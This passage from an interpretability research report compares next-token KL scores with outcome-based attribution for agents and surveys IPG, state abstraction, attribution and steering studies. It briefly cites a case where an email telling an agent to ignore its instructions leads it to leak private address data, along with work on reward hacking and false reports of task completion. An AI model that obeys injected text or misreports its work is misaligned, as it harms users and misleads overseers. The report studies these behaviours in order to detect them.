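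IPG differs from outcome relevance because α scales all the parts together. Suppose the agent deletes the backup if at least one of two copies of a feature is working, and each copy works with probability equal to its strength. At full strength, removing either copy alone changes nothing, so each has an outcome relevance of zero, and the gradient is also zero. Removing both prevents every deletion. IPG gives each copy a score of 0.5, which is more useful here than zero, but the score measures the copy's share of a joint effect and doesn't predict the effect of removing that copy alone.

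For the scores to add up to the total effect, the network would have to generate new runs at each setting of α, but the formula uses only runs from the original network. As printed, the formula also relates each token only to the activity at the same position, so it would give no credit to a rhyme sound that the network stores at the end of one line and reads at the end of the next. However, a later step in the derivation uses the probability of the entire run, which does include such delayed effects.

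### What the selected parts do

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested IPG mainly on the Qwen mathematics model and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored either individual coordinates of the residual stream, which they call neurons, or SAE features. When they used an SAE, they added its reconstruction error back so that only their deliberate changes affected the network.

Ablating the top-ranked features in the Qwen model reduced its accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.0% to 28.8%, while ablating randomly chosen ones reduced it to 59.8%. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, ablating the top-ranked features lowered the score from 12.1 to 10.8, and ablating random ones lowered it to 9.8. The top-ranked features therefore matter for mathematics in particular.

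They also amplified the selected parts, for example by 10%, and compared the results with amplifying parts chosen in other ways. These are the accuracies of the Qwen model:

| Test | Original | Random neurons | Most active neurons | IPG neurons | IPG features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.4% | 82.9% | 82.6% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| MATH-500 | 63.0% | 63.2% | 63.4% | 65.8% | 66.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
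| GPQA-Diamond | 24.8% | 26.8% | 25.8% | 33.3% | 35.4% |

The AIME row is weak evidence because the gain is only three problems and amplifying the most active neurons worked equally well. The largest gain over the alternatives was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Amplifying IPG features also improved Llama on all four tests, by 1.5 points on GSM8K, 2.2 on MATH-500, 6.6 on GPQA-Diamond, and four problems on AIME.

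Of three other baselines, one picks neurons that respond to words for arithmetic operations, one picks SAE features that respond to words such as "wait" and "but", and one amplifies a direction that separates worked solutions from strings of random letters. On MATH-500, these changed the Qwen model's accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.0 points.

The choice of outcome measure had a large effect. GPQA accuracy rose to 35.4% when a reward model, a separate neural network, graded the answers for IPG, and to only 26.8% when a simple rule checked whether the final answer was correct. The reward model gives partial credit, which provides more information per run. But using it selects the parts that raise the reward model's grade, which is slightly different from selecting the parts that make answers correct.

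Li, Zhang and colleagues also applied IPG to answer length and harmlessness. For answer length, they found neurons in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B that, when amplified, gradually shortened the model's answers without reducing accuracy. For harmlessness, weakening the selected neurons in another small Qwen model reduced the share of harmless responses from 89.5% to 85.8%. Amplifying them raised it only from 89.5% to 90.3%.

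The comparison most relevant to this report is between IPG and three standard attribution methods that score neurons on fixed text. These methods measure how much each neuron contributes to the log-probability of the tokens in answers the model has already written. Amplifying the neurons they selected brought MATH-500 accuracy to between 64.0% and 64.8%, compared with 65.8% for IPG. The gap between IPG and the best of the three is only five problems out of 500, so scoring neurons on fixed text also found many useful ones.

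The rankings themselves differed more. To build a reference set, Li, Zhang and colleagues ablated random groups of neurons while the model wrote its answers and noted which groups reduced accuracy most. IPG's top 5% of neurons overlapped with this set by 30% on average in the Qwen model and by 25% in the DeepSeek model, whose answers run to about 4,000 tokens. The three other methods overlapped with it by 6% to 9%, hardly better than chance. IPG is clearly closer to direct ablation, but most of the neurons it selects are still different. Part of the mismatch may come from the reference set, since a group that reduces accuracy when ablated can contain neurons that have no effect on it.

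Li, Zhang and colleagues changed only the highest-scoring parts, so none of these experiments tests whether the low-scoring parts can be removed, as they would be in a simplified network.

### When two internal states may merge

Besides deleting parts, one can simplify a network by treating two internal states as the same, as an SAE does whenever it gives two different activations the same reconstruction. Researchers in reinforcement learning have long studied when such merging is safe. They describe an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving to other states, and a reward for each step. A state's value is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward.

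Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted the rules for merging states into five types. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarize what each type preserves. Four of them are easy to picture with a robot that collects coins from chests in different rooms:

| Rooms merge if they share | Example of two rooms that merge | What the merged model preserves |
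|---|---|---|
| Rewards and next states for every action (bisimulation) | Rooms that differ only in wall color | The one-step model, and with it the optimal policy |
| The value of every action, with optimal play afterwards | One chest of 10 coins; two chests of 5, one after the other | Action values and the optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | The same best chest, but different second-best ones | The optimal policy, though a standard learning method may never settle |
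| The best action only | A chest of 10 coins; a chest of 1 coin | The best action in each room, but planning can fail |

The remaining type, between the first two in strictness, requires equal action values under every policy. "Next states" in the first row means next groups of states. As *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) explains, bisimilar states may lead to different states as long as they lead to each group with the same probability. The idea builds on a 1960 result about when the states of a random process can be lumped together.

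A simple example shows the failure in the last row. Suppose the door to the 10-coin room costs 2 coins and the door to the 1-coin room is free. The best action in both rooms is to open the chest, so the rule merges the rooms. In the merged model, both doors lead to the same room, so a robot that plans with it takes the free door and ends up with 1 coin instead of 8.

A next-token test has the same weakness. We can apply the theory to a language model by treating tokens as actions and the outcome measure as a reward at the end of the run. The state is everything in the network that later tokens can depend on, including the stored keys and values. Two states with the same next-token probabilities match on the current action, as the rooms do, but may lead to different futures. Bisimulation also requires the states to keep matching after every possible next token, as the exact belief states of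 the artificial text sources do.

Bisimulation is too strict when only outcomes matter, because it would treat "so" and "therefore" as different if the choice affected any later wording. A rule from *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) fits better. It merges situations if a fixed policy gets the same distribution of total rewards from each of them. The original network is such a policy. The paper proves that this rule never needs more groups than bisimulation and predicts that it will need far fewer in practice.

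A researcher could test the rule with activation patching, by checking whether the outcome probabilities stay the same after the swap. Nobody seems to have published a simplification of a language model's activations on this basis, though several projects come close:

- *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2021) merges neurons so that a smaller network computes exactly the same function. It notes that such exact reductions are limited in how far they can shrink a network.
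- Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, allow a small error and compute how far the outputs of two networks can differ on the same inputs. Their networks produce one output per input, so they have no long runs to consider.
- Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, merge the states of simulated environments for testing AI agents. They find a trade-off in which the most compact models are harder to interpret, which could also affect simplified networks.

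The closest work merges text instead of activations. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) replaced an agent's growing transcript with a short summary that a program updates at every step. They considered matching the agent's action probabilities, but required only that its success rate stay at 90% or more of the original. They proved that the difference in success rates can't exceed the sum, over all steps, of the total variation distances between the action probabilities of the original agent and the agent using the summary. Matching these probabilities closely is therefore enough to preserve success, but not necessary, and the looser requirement can allow a shorter summary.

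In a text-based household game, one program summarized the agent's transcript, keeping little more than the agent's location, the places already searched, the target's location, what the agent was holding, and the stage of the task. With these summaries, the agent succeeded in 96% of episodes, compared with 100% with the full transcript, and used 71% less input. Across all ten kinds of task tested, the success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher with the summaries, a difference that could be due to chance.

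Their requirement only limits drops in success, so a summary that makes the agent more successful always passes. That suits someone who wants an agent that is cheap to run, but an interpretability researcher would have to count improvements as errors too, because a summary that makes the agent succeed more often doesn't accurately describe the original agent.

In practice, merged states match only approximately, and the simulation lemma bounds how the errors add up. It compares one policy in two models of the same world. Suppose that the rewards agree and that the next-state probabilities differ by at most ε, the sum of the absolute differences. Over H steps that each pay up to 1, the classical bound on the difference in total reward is

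ε × H(H − 1) / 4

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this counts some errors repeatedly, as though runs that had already diverged could diverge again. Their replacement for the same case is

H − (2/ε) × [ 1 − (1 − ε/2)ᴴ ]

For ε = 0.002 and H = 1,000, the classical bound is 500 and the new bound is 368. For H = 10,000, the classical bound is 50,000, five times the largest possible reward, and the new bound is 9,000. Lobel and Parr use an example much like the earlier imitation learner, which scores nothing after its first mistake, to prove that no general bound can be tighter. A useful guarantee for merged states would therefore also depend on how well the agent can recover from mistakes.

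### Noise, redundancy and rare outcomes

A gradient estimate can be too noisy to rank parts correctly. The synonym feature has no effect on deletion, but it affects 100 tokens in every run, and each token adds a random term to the estimate. The deletion feature has a true gradient of 0.51. With 100 runs, the estimate at full strength has a standard error of 0.08 for the deletion feature and 0.28 for the synonym feature. If the network had 1,000 such synonym features, about 40 of them would rank above the deletion feature by chance with 100 runs, and practically none would with 1,000 runs.

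Researchers can use more runs here because each run helps score all the parts at once. In one test on GSM8K, Li, Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy from 82.4% to 82.8% by amplifying parts they had selected with a single question, and to about 83.5% with 50 to 500 questions. A researcher can also use the gradient only to shortlist parts and then ablate them directly. Testing 100 features this way would take about 21 million tokens, under 1% of the number needed to test every feature.

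Averaging over questions can also hide effects that differ in sign from question to question. If a part raises the chance of success by 30 points on half of the questions and lowers it by 30 points on the other half, its average outcome relevance is zero. Averaging separately over each kind of question can reveal such a part. Averaging the absolute values for single questions would also detect it, but noise inflates this average, so the method needs more runs per question.

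The linear approximation is a problem mainly when parts interact. The path integral handles a single part whose effect is nonlinear, and it gives credit to spare copies, but it follows only one path, on which all the parts increase together. Other combinations of parts can behave differently, as the adversarial ablations of the weight decomposition showed. IPG's overlap with direct ablation was 25% to 30%, so it is risky to drop parts based on their scores alone.

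Rare outcomes are harder. If the agent does something disastrous in 1 of 10,000 runs, then 1,000 runs have only about a 10% chance of containing a single instance:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.095

In the other 90% of cases, every run gets the same grade, so every advantage is zero and every part appears irrelevant. It takes about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one instance, and ranking parts requires many instances.

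Two methods avoid this problem if the researcher knows where the outcome arises. If it depends on a single command after a failing test, the researcher can read the network's probability for that command at that position, even if it is 1 in 10,000, and differentiate it. The other method is importance sampling, in which the researcher raises the probability of the command to 1 in 10 at that position, collects about 100 instances in 1,000 runs, and counts each one as a thousandth of an instance. The resulting estimate has a standard error of about 10%, whereas 1,000 unaltered runs would usually contain no instances. Neither method works for a disaster that can come about in many unforeseen ways, because the researcher doesn't know which position to use.

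### Outcomes that nobody listed

The best argument for next-token scores is that they don't depend on a list of outcomes. Suppose a researcher grades a coding agent on whether it fixes the bug and whether it skips any tests. The agent also sometimes writes a password into a log file, which nobody thought to check. A feature that controls only this behavior has an outcome relevance of zero for both outcomes, so a simplified network without it would be judged faithful.

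Ranking parts by KL doesn't require choosing an outcome in advance. If removing the feature lowers the probability of writing the password from 0.20 to 0.01, the KL over the run is at least 0.43 nats, even if nobody thought to check for passwords. By the same inequality that limits what KL can rule out, a small enough total KL would limit the change in the probability of every outcome, including those nobody listed. This matters most when interpretability is used, as it often is, to find out what a model does before anyone knows what to look for.

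In practice, though, a researcher using a budget based on average KL could discard the password feature, just like the deletion feature. It helps more to read the text at the positions where the feature changes the predictions most. A reader would notice a password in a log file, even though the feature hardly changes the average KL.

Measuring more outcomes also helps, such as deleted files, messages sent and answer length. For common outcomes this takes little extra work, because a program can grade the same runs in many ways. People or other models still need to read some of the runs, because the program only checks for outcomes that someone anticipated.

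The two kinds of score work better together than alone. A part is a reasonable candidate for removal only if it has a small total KL, including its delayed effect on later tokens, and a small outcome relevance for every outcome on the list. In the example, this rule would keep both the synonym feature and the deletion feature. If that leaves too much detail, the researcher can look at parts that have a high KL but affect no listed outcome. Some will control only wording and can be removed, while others may affect an outcome that should be added to the list.

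Thousands of parts that are each negligible can still matter together, so the final test should remove all the candidates from the network at once and have it generate text. This test takes much less compute than ranking the parts, because the number of runs doesn't depend on how many parts are removed.

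## Applying the tests to agents

An agent's run depends on its environment as well as on the network. Suppose an agent has to book a flight for May 3, and at its second step it reads "3/5" in an email as March 5. It then compares fares, enters the passenger's name and pays, all correctly except that the date is wrong. The mistake shows only on the confirmation page. An agent that had read the date correctly would have received different search results, so from then on the two agents would have worked from different text. Even the correct agent can fail if someone else buys the last seat, although its network computes the same thing as it would have in a successful run.

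*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) states that an agent usually commits to a harmful action at a different step from the one that carries it out. A researcher who studies only the network's activity during a harmful payment would therefore usually miss the step where the agent committed to making it.

### Localizability, stationarity and the closed system

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues argue in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* that the methods for finding circuits rest on assumptions that hold for short prompts and fail for agents. One of these assumptions is localizability, which means that a few parts of the model and positions in the text within one step account for the behavior. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", for example, the verb is plural because of "keys", and a researcher can confirm this by changing the word to "key". But an agent's next command may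 depend on the task, the current page and everything it has done so far.

Stationarity means that inputs stay comparable. Activation patching needs two runs on nearly identical prompts, but two agents' transcripts no longer match once their actions differ. The closed-system assumption is that the network's computation alone determines the result, which is false if a website the agent uses changes between runs.

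These objections count more against circuit-finding than against comparing whole runs. Comparing runs doesn't require a closed system, because the environment's replies cancel out of the KL over runs and chance events average out. It doesn't require stationarity either, because both networks predict the next token from the same transcript at every position. Localizability does matter for anyone who wants a short explanation, because if a behavior depends on thousands of parts, no small network will reproduce it, though ablation can still measure the parts' effect. A later version of the paper, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026), lists only localizability and stationarity.

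The earlier version also divides agents' failures into two kinds. A surface-level failure is an error in the text itself, such as a command without its closing bracket. In a trajectory-level failure, the text is well formed but the agent chooses the wrong action. In one example, an agent was told to find Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup statistics on espn.com but ended up on Wikipedia. Next-token scores on ordinary text could well detect the loss of a model's ability to close brackets, since brackets are common in web pages and code. They are much less likely to detect the loss of an agent's ability to stay on the website it was told to use. Aghzal and colleagues concede that some failures fall between the two kinds.

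### A web agent that invents page elements

To illustrate the argument, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, was given tasks on live websites. At each step, a program listed the actions available on the page and the model had to choose one. In 300 episodes it took 2,071 actions, and 32.6% of them were not on the list. The most common error was naming a page element that didn't exist, such as a search box. For example, when the model had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the site of the car retailer CarMax, it tried to type into a nonexistent box labeled "Search make, model, or keyword" when it could have clicked a link called "Shop".

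Aghzal and colleagues first changed one part of the network at a time. Multiplying the output of one feed-forward layer by ten could turn a valid action into an invalid one, but the invalid action was gibberish beginning "VA R-1000000000", not a plausible search box. That layer can therefore break the output without being the source of the mistakes the model makes on its own.

They then changed several parts at once. The best combination tripled the output of all attention heads in layer 22 and halved the feed-forward output in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of the invented actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. At these rates, it would make about 60 corrections and 34 new mistakes over all 2,071 actions. Another combination fixed 5.9% and broke 27.6%.

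Changing the activations along a single direction worked much better. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt could predict an invented action before the model had written anything, with an AUC of 0.80, meaning that it scored a random invented action above a random valid one 80% of the time. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction fixed 85% of the invented actions and broke 7% of the valid ones. But when Aghzal and colleagues presented the actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, pushing fixed only 58%. A direction found with one agent program may therefore work less well in another.

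The model could also get the same information from more than one place. In half of the valid steps, the model had used the same element before, so when the researchers disrupted the list of actions with random noise, it could recover the element's name from the record of its earlier actions. An ablation test would therefore have to remove both sources together.

The researchers mostly failed to build matched pairs for activation patching. When they deleted the model's chosen action from the list, the model invented an element in only 38% of cases. Otherwise it picked another valid action, and the two runs were no longer comparable after a single step. A pretrained SAE with 131,072 features didn't help either, because the features that differed most between invented and valid actions had no clear connection to web navigation.

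This is good evidence that none of the groups of heads and layers tested controls the mistake in this model. It doesn't show that agents lack compact circuits. The study covers one model with 7 billion weights, far weaker than current agents, on one kind of task. The interventions also scaled whole heads and layers, so they could miss a circuit made of small pieces of many layers. The 85% result suggests that something compact does exist, since changing one direction at one layer corrected most of the mistakes. Because the rates measure single actions, they don't show whether the agent completed more tasks.

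The mistake is also an odd example of a trajectory-level failure, because a program could catch it by checking the action against the list. Aghzal and colleagues classify it as one because the model seems to settle on a strategy, such as searching, before finding a page element that would make that strategy possible.

### Tracing an action to earlier events

Other researchers look for the cause of an action in the transcript. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveal the transcript to the model one event at a time, where an event might be a user's message or a tool's reply. They record how much each event raises the probability of the action a that the agent finally took:

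gᵢ = ln p(a | c₁ … cᵢ) − ln p(a | c₁ … cᵢ₋₁)

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the events in order. If a message raises the probability of an action from 1% to 40%, its score is ln 40, or 3.7 nats. Within the highest-scoring events, they then score each sentence by deleting it and by keeping it alone.

In one case, a financial assistant instructed to favor extreme frugality recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring event was a message in which the user said an expensive laptop had helped earn $800. Across the test cases, 94% of the time the top-ranked sentence was one that all five human annotators had marked. But the researchers used only eight cases, which they had constructed for the purpose.

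The method did much worse on a larger benchmark. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, collected 1,351 runs and labeled the main cause of one action in each. Adding events one at a time ranked the labeled cause first in 36.9% of runs. Deleting one event at a time, and measuring how much less likely the action became, did so in 53.7%. Both methods did worse when other events came between the cause and the action:

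| Action to explain | Adding events: cause just before | Adding events: cause further back | Deleting events: cause just before | Deleting events: cause further back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step toward the user's task | 100% | 47% | 100% | 12% |
| Unsafe action | 41% | 30% | 85% | 37% |
| Refusal | 18% | 13% | 95% | 45% |

The two scores of 100% mean little, because in those runs only a system message and the user's instruction came before the action. A language model helped produce the labels, and in some runs the action may have other plausible causes. Still, the scores drop sharply with distance, and researchers need such a method most for long runs.

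Both methods rescore an action that the agent has already taken. Replay, which Shah uses, changes something at one step and lets the agent continue, so it measures what the agent would do next. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) describes replays in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, with a guidance message inserted at each step in turn. None of the tested uncertainty measures correctly ranked the steps by how much the guidance changed the final score. This is a reason to be cautious about using entropy to find an agent's decisive steps, although entropy was a good guide to where reinforcement learning changes a model's predictions.

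Reinforcement learning for agents also requires estimating which steps mattered, so that training can reward or penalize them. *My FAULT* (2026) tests these estimates, called "credit" scores, in ALFWorld, a text-based household game. It checks how highly they rank the step that a language-model judge marked as the decisive mistake in each failed run. On a scale where 1 means always ranking that step first, random ranking scored 0.266, a common method called GiGPO scored 0.303, and the paper's own method scored 0.494.

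The reference for such tests can be unreliable too. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) sampled 27,520 continuations from 172 steps in ALFWorld, in two independent sets. The estimated effects of changing an action, based on 16 continuations per option, had a linear correlation of 0.736 between the sets but a rank correlation of only 0.330. Probably a few large effects were similar in both sets, while the order of the rest was largely due to chance.

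Zhang also replaced actions in 30 failed runs at steps chosen using credit scores. The success rate was 8.5 percentage points higher than when the agent repeated its original action at the same steps. But it was only 3.3 points higher than when actions were replaced at random steps, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from trying a different action, regardless of the step.

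Credit scores can still be useful for training. In *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shuffling the scores among the steps of each run lowered the trained agent's success rate in ALFWorld from 96.9% to 88.5%.

All these methods attribute actions to events in the transcript rather than to internal parts of the network. In another case that Qian and colleagues constructed, an email told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions and send private address data to a stranger, and the agent did so. Their method correctly identified the email as the cause. But it can't show which features made the network treat an email's text as a command, and a simplified network must keep those features to reproduce the leak. Knowing the event still narrows the search, because a researcher can start by ablating features only at the email's token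 positions.

### Do interpretability tools help to predict behavior?

Anthropic has tested whether tools that read a model's activations help explain its behavior. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that looks for unexpected behavior in a model's responses, edits the prompt, and measures how often the behavior still occurs. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original transcript and estimated how likely a particular edit was to change the behavior. In some versions of the test, it could also use an SAE or one of two tools that describe activations in words.

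None of the tools improved the predictions for either target model or for any of the three families of predicting models. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, which were already visible in the transcript. It almost never included whether one caused the other.

Most of the behaviors were simple, such as a coding mistake or an unusual choice in a short story, so the result may not carry over to an agent that deceives a grader. The tools only read activations, so the result isn't evidence against ablation. The result fits the evidence from rhymes and brackets that a network can contain information without using it. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive, and that researchers should ideally test them by changing the prompt or the activations.

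### Changing a feature and counting actions

A few studies have changed a feature inside an agent and measured how the agent's actions changed. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, found a direction in the activations that controls whether a model calls a tool. They computed it as the average activations on prompts where a call was likely minus the average on prompts where one was unlikely. Adding twice this difference to the activations of Qwen3-4B raised the share of questions on which it called a tool from 7% to 82%, and subtracting the same amount lowered the share to zero. With a working search tool, the model's accuracy on questions about obscure facts rose from 29% to as much as 56%.

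They also measured a next-token effect, the log-probability of the marker that opens a tool call. Subtracting the direction lowered this log-probability by 20 to 27 nats for six tools that they hadn't used to find it. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to reporting both kinds of effect, but a drop in one token's log-probability is not a KL divergence, which also depends on the token's original probability. A drop of 20 nats would give a KL of nearly 20 nats if the marker had a probability of 99%, but only 0.02 nats if it had a probability of 1 in 1,000. The interventions were also very strong, and most runs consisted of a single question, so the results don't show whether small changes matter in long runs.

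Their ablations show how much depends on the meaning of "removing" a feature. This is how often two models called a tool on 150 questions:

| Activity along the direction | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5% | 37% |
| Set to its average | 3% | 61% |
| Set to zero | 11% | 90% |

Removing this direction made both models call tools more often, even though more activity along it leads to more tool calls. The average activity is negative in both models, so setting it to zero raises it. Even setting it to the average changed Gemma's behavior a lot, because that erases the differences between questions. The outcome relevance of this direction in Gemma is therefore −0.53 with one ablation and −0.24 with the other.

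Work on longer tasks has concentrated on outcomes. In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) steer an agent with directions computed from its earlier successes and failures. This raised Qwen3-8B's success rate in ALFWorld from 39.6% to 56.7%. A simpler steering method raised it to 47.0%, but cut the average score in WebShop, a simulated online store, from 46.3 to 20.7. A type of intervention that helps in one environment can thus seriously harm performance in another. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) describes a similar design for bad behavior, in which researchers steer against a "reward-hack" direction and count actions such as falsely reporting a task as complete.

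None of these studies seems to report both the KL at each action and the change in an outcome for the same ablation. There is still no direct test of whether detail with a negligible effect on next-token predictions can change what an agent does.

### How to run the missing test

The test should use internal parts that a next-token criterion would discard. A researcher could score many parts on transcripts of the original agent and choose 50 whose removal adds less than 0.001 nats of KL per token. Half could be the parts with the highest estimated outcome relevance, since removing these is most likely to change what the agent does. The other half should be chosen at random from parts with about the same KL. Without them, the test could show that some low-KL parts affect the agent's behavior, but not how common such parts are.

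Every run of a task should start from the same saved state, for example a copy of a program with one failing test. The environment's random events should match too, and sharing a random seed isn't always enough. If the environment draws a new random number for each request, one extra request by an agent changes the numbers used for all its later requests. It is better to determine each reply from the request and the current state, so that the same search in the same state always returns the same results. Live websites are unsuitable because their results can change between runs.

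For each starting state, the researcher runs the original agent and the ablated one as a pair, then runs the original again as a control. Pairing requires fewer runs because both agents tend to fail at hard tasks and succeed at easy ones. Detecting a rise in success from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 unpaired runs of each agent, but about 460 pairs are enough if the two outcomes differ in only 15% of pairs.

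Each network must also score the other's transcripts. The researcher then sums the KL over the tokens of each action, excluding tool output. The ablated agent's runs give the KL in the other direction, which *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) breaks down token by token for steered models.

The log can be used to check the experiment, because a change in an outcome requires a minimum total KL on the original's runs. For the earlier rise in skipped tests, that minimum is 0.016 nats. If the logged total were clearly lower, either the sample missed the situations that matter or the environment behaved differently for the two agents.

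To find where an effect arises, the researcher can restore the state saved before an action in one of the ablated agent's runs. The ablated network rereads the transcript and writes that one action, then the original network takes over. Comparing the outcome with that of a run where the original network also writes the action gives the δ of the earlier token-level formula, but for a whole action. The researcher should also repeat the main comparison with more than one kind of ablation, given how differently Gemma behaved when its tool direction was set to zero rather than to its average.

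If removing the 50 parts, first one at a time and then all together, changes no measured outcome by more than chance would, the next-token criterion is good enough for that agent and those outcomes. If outcomes change roughly in line with the total KL, multiplying the per-token score by the length of the run would be enough. But if parts with the same total KL have very different effects on what the agent does, no limit on KL alone can separate the parts that matter from those that don't, unless it is so strict that it keeps nearly everything.
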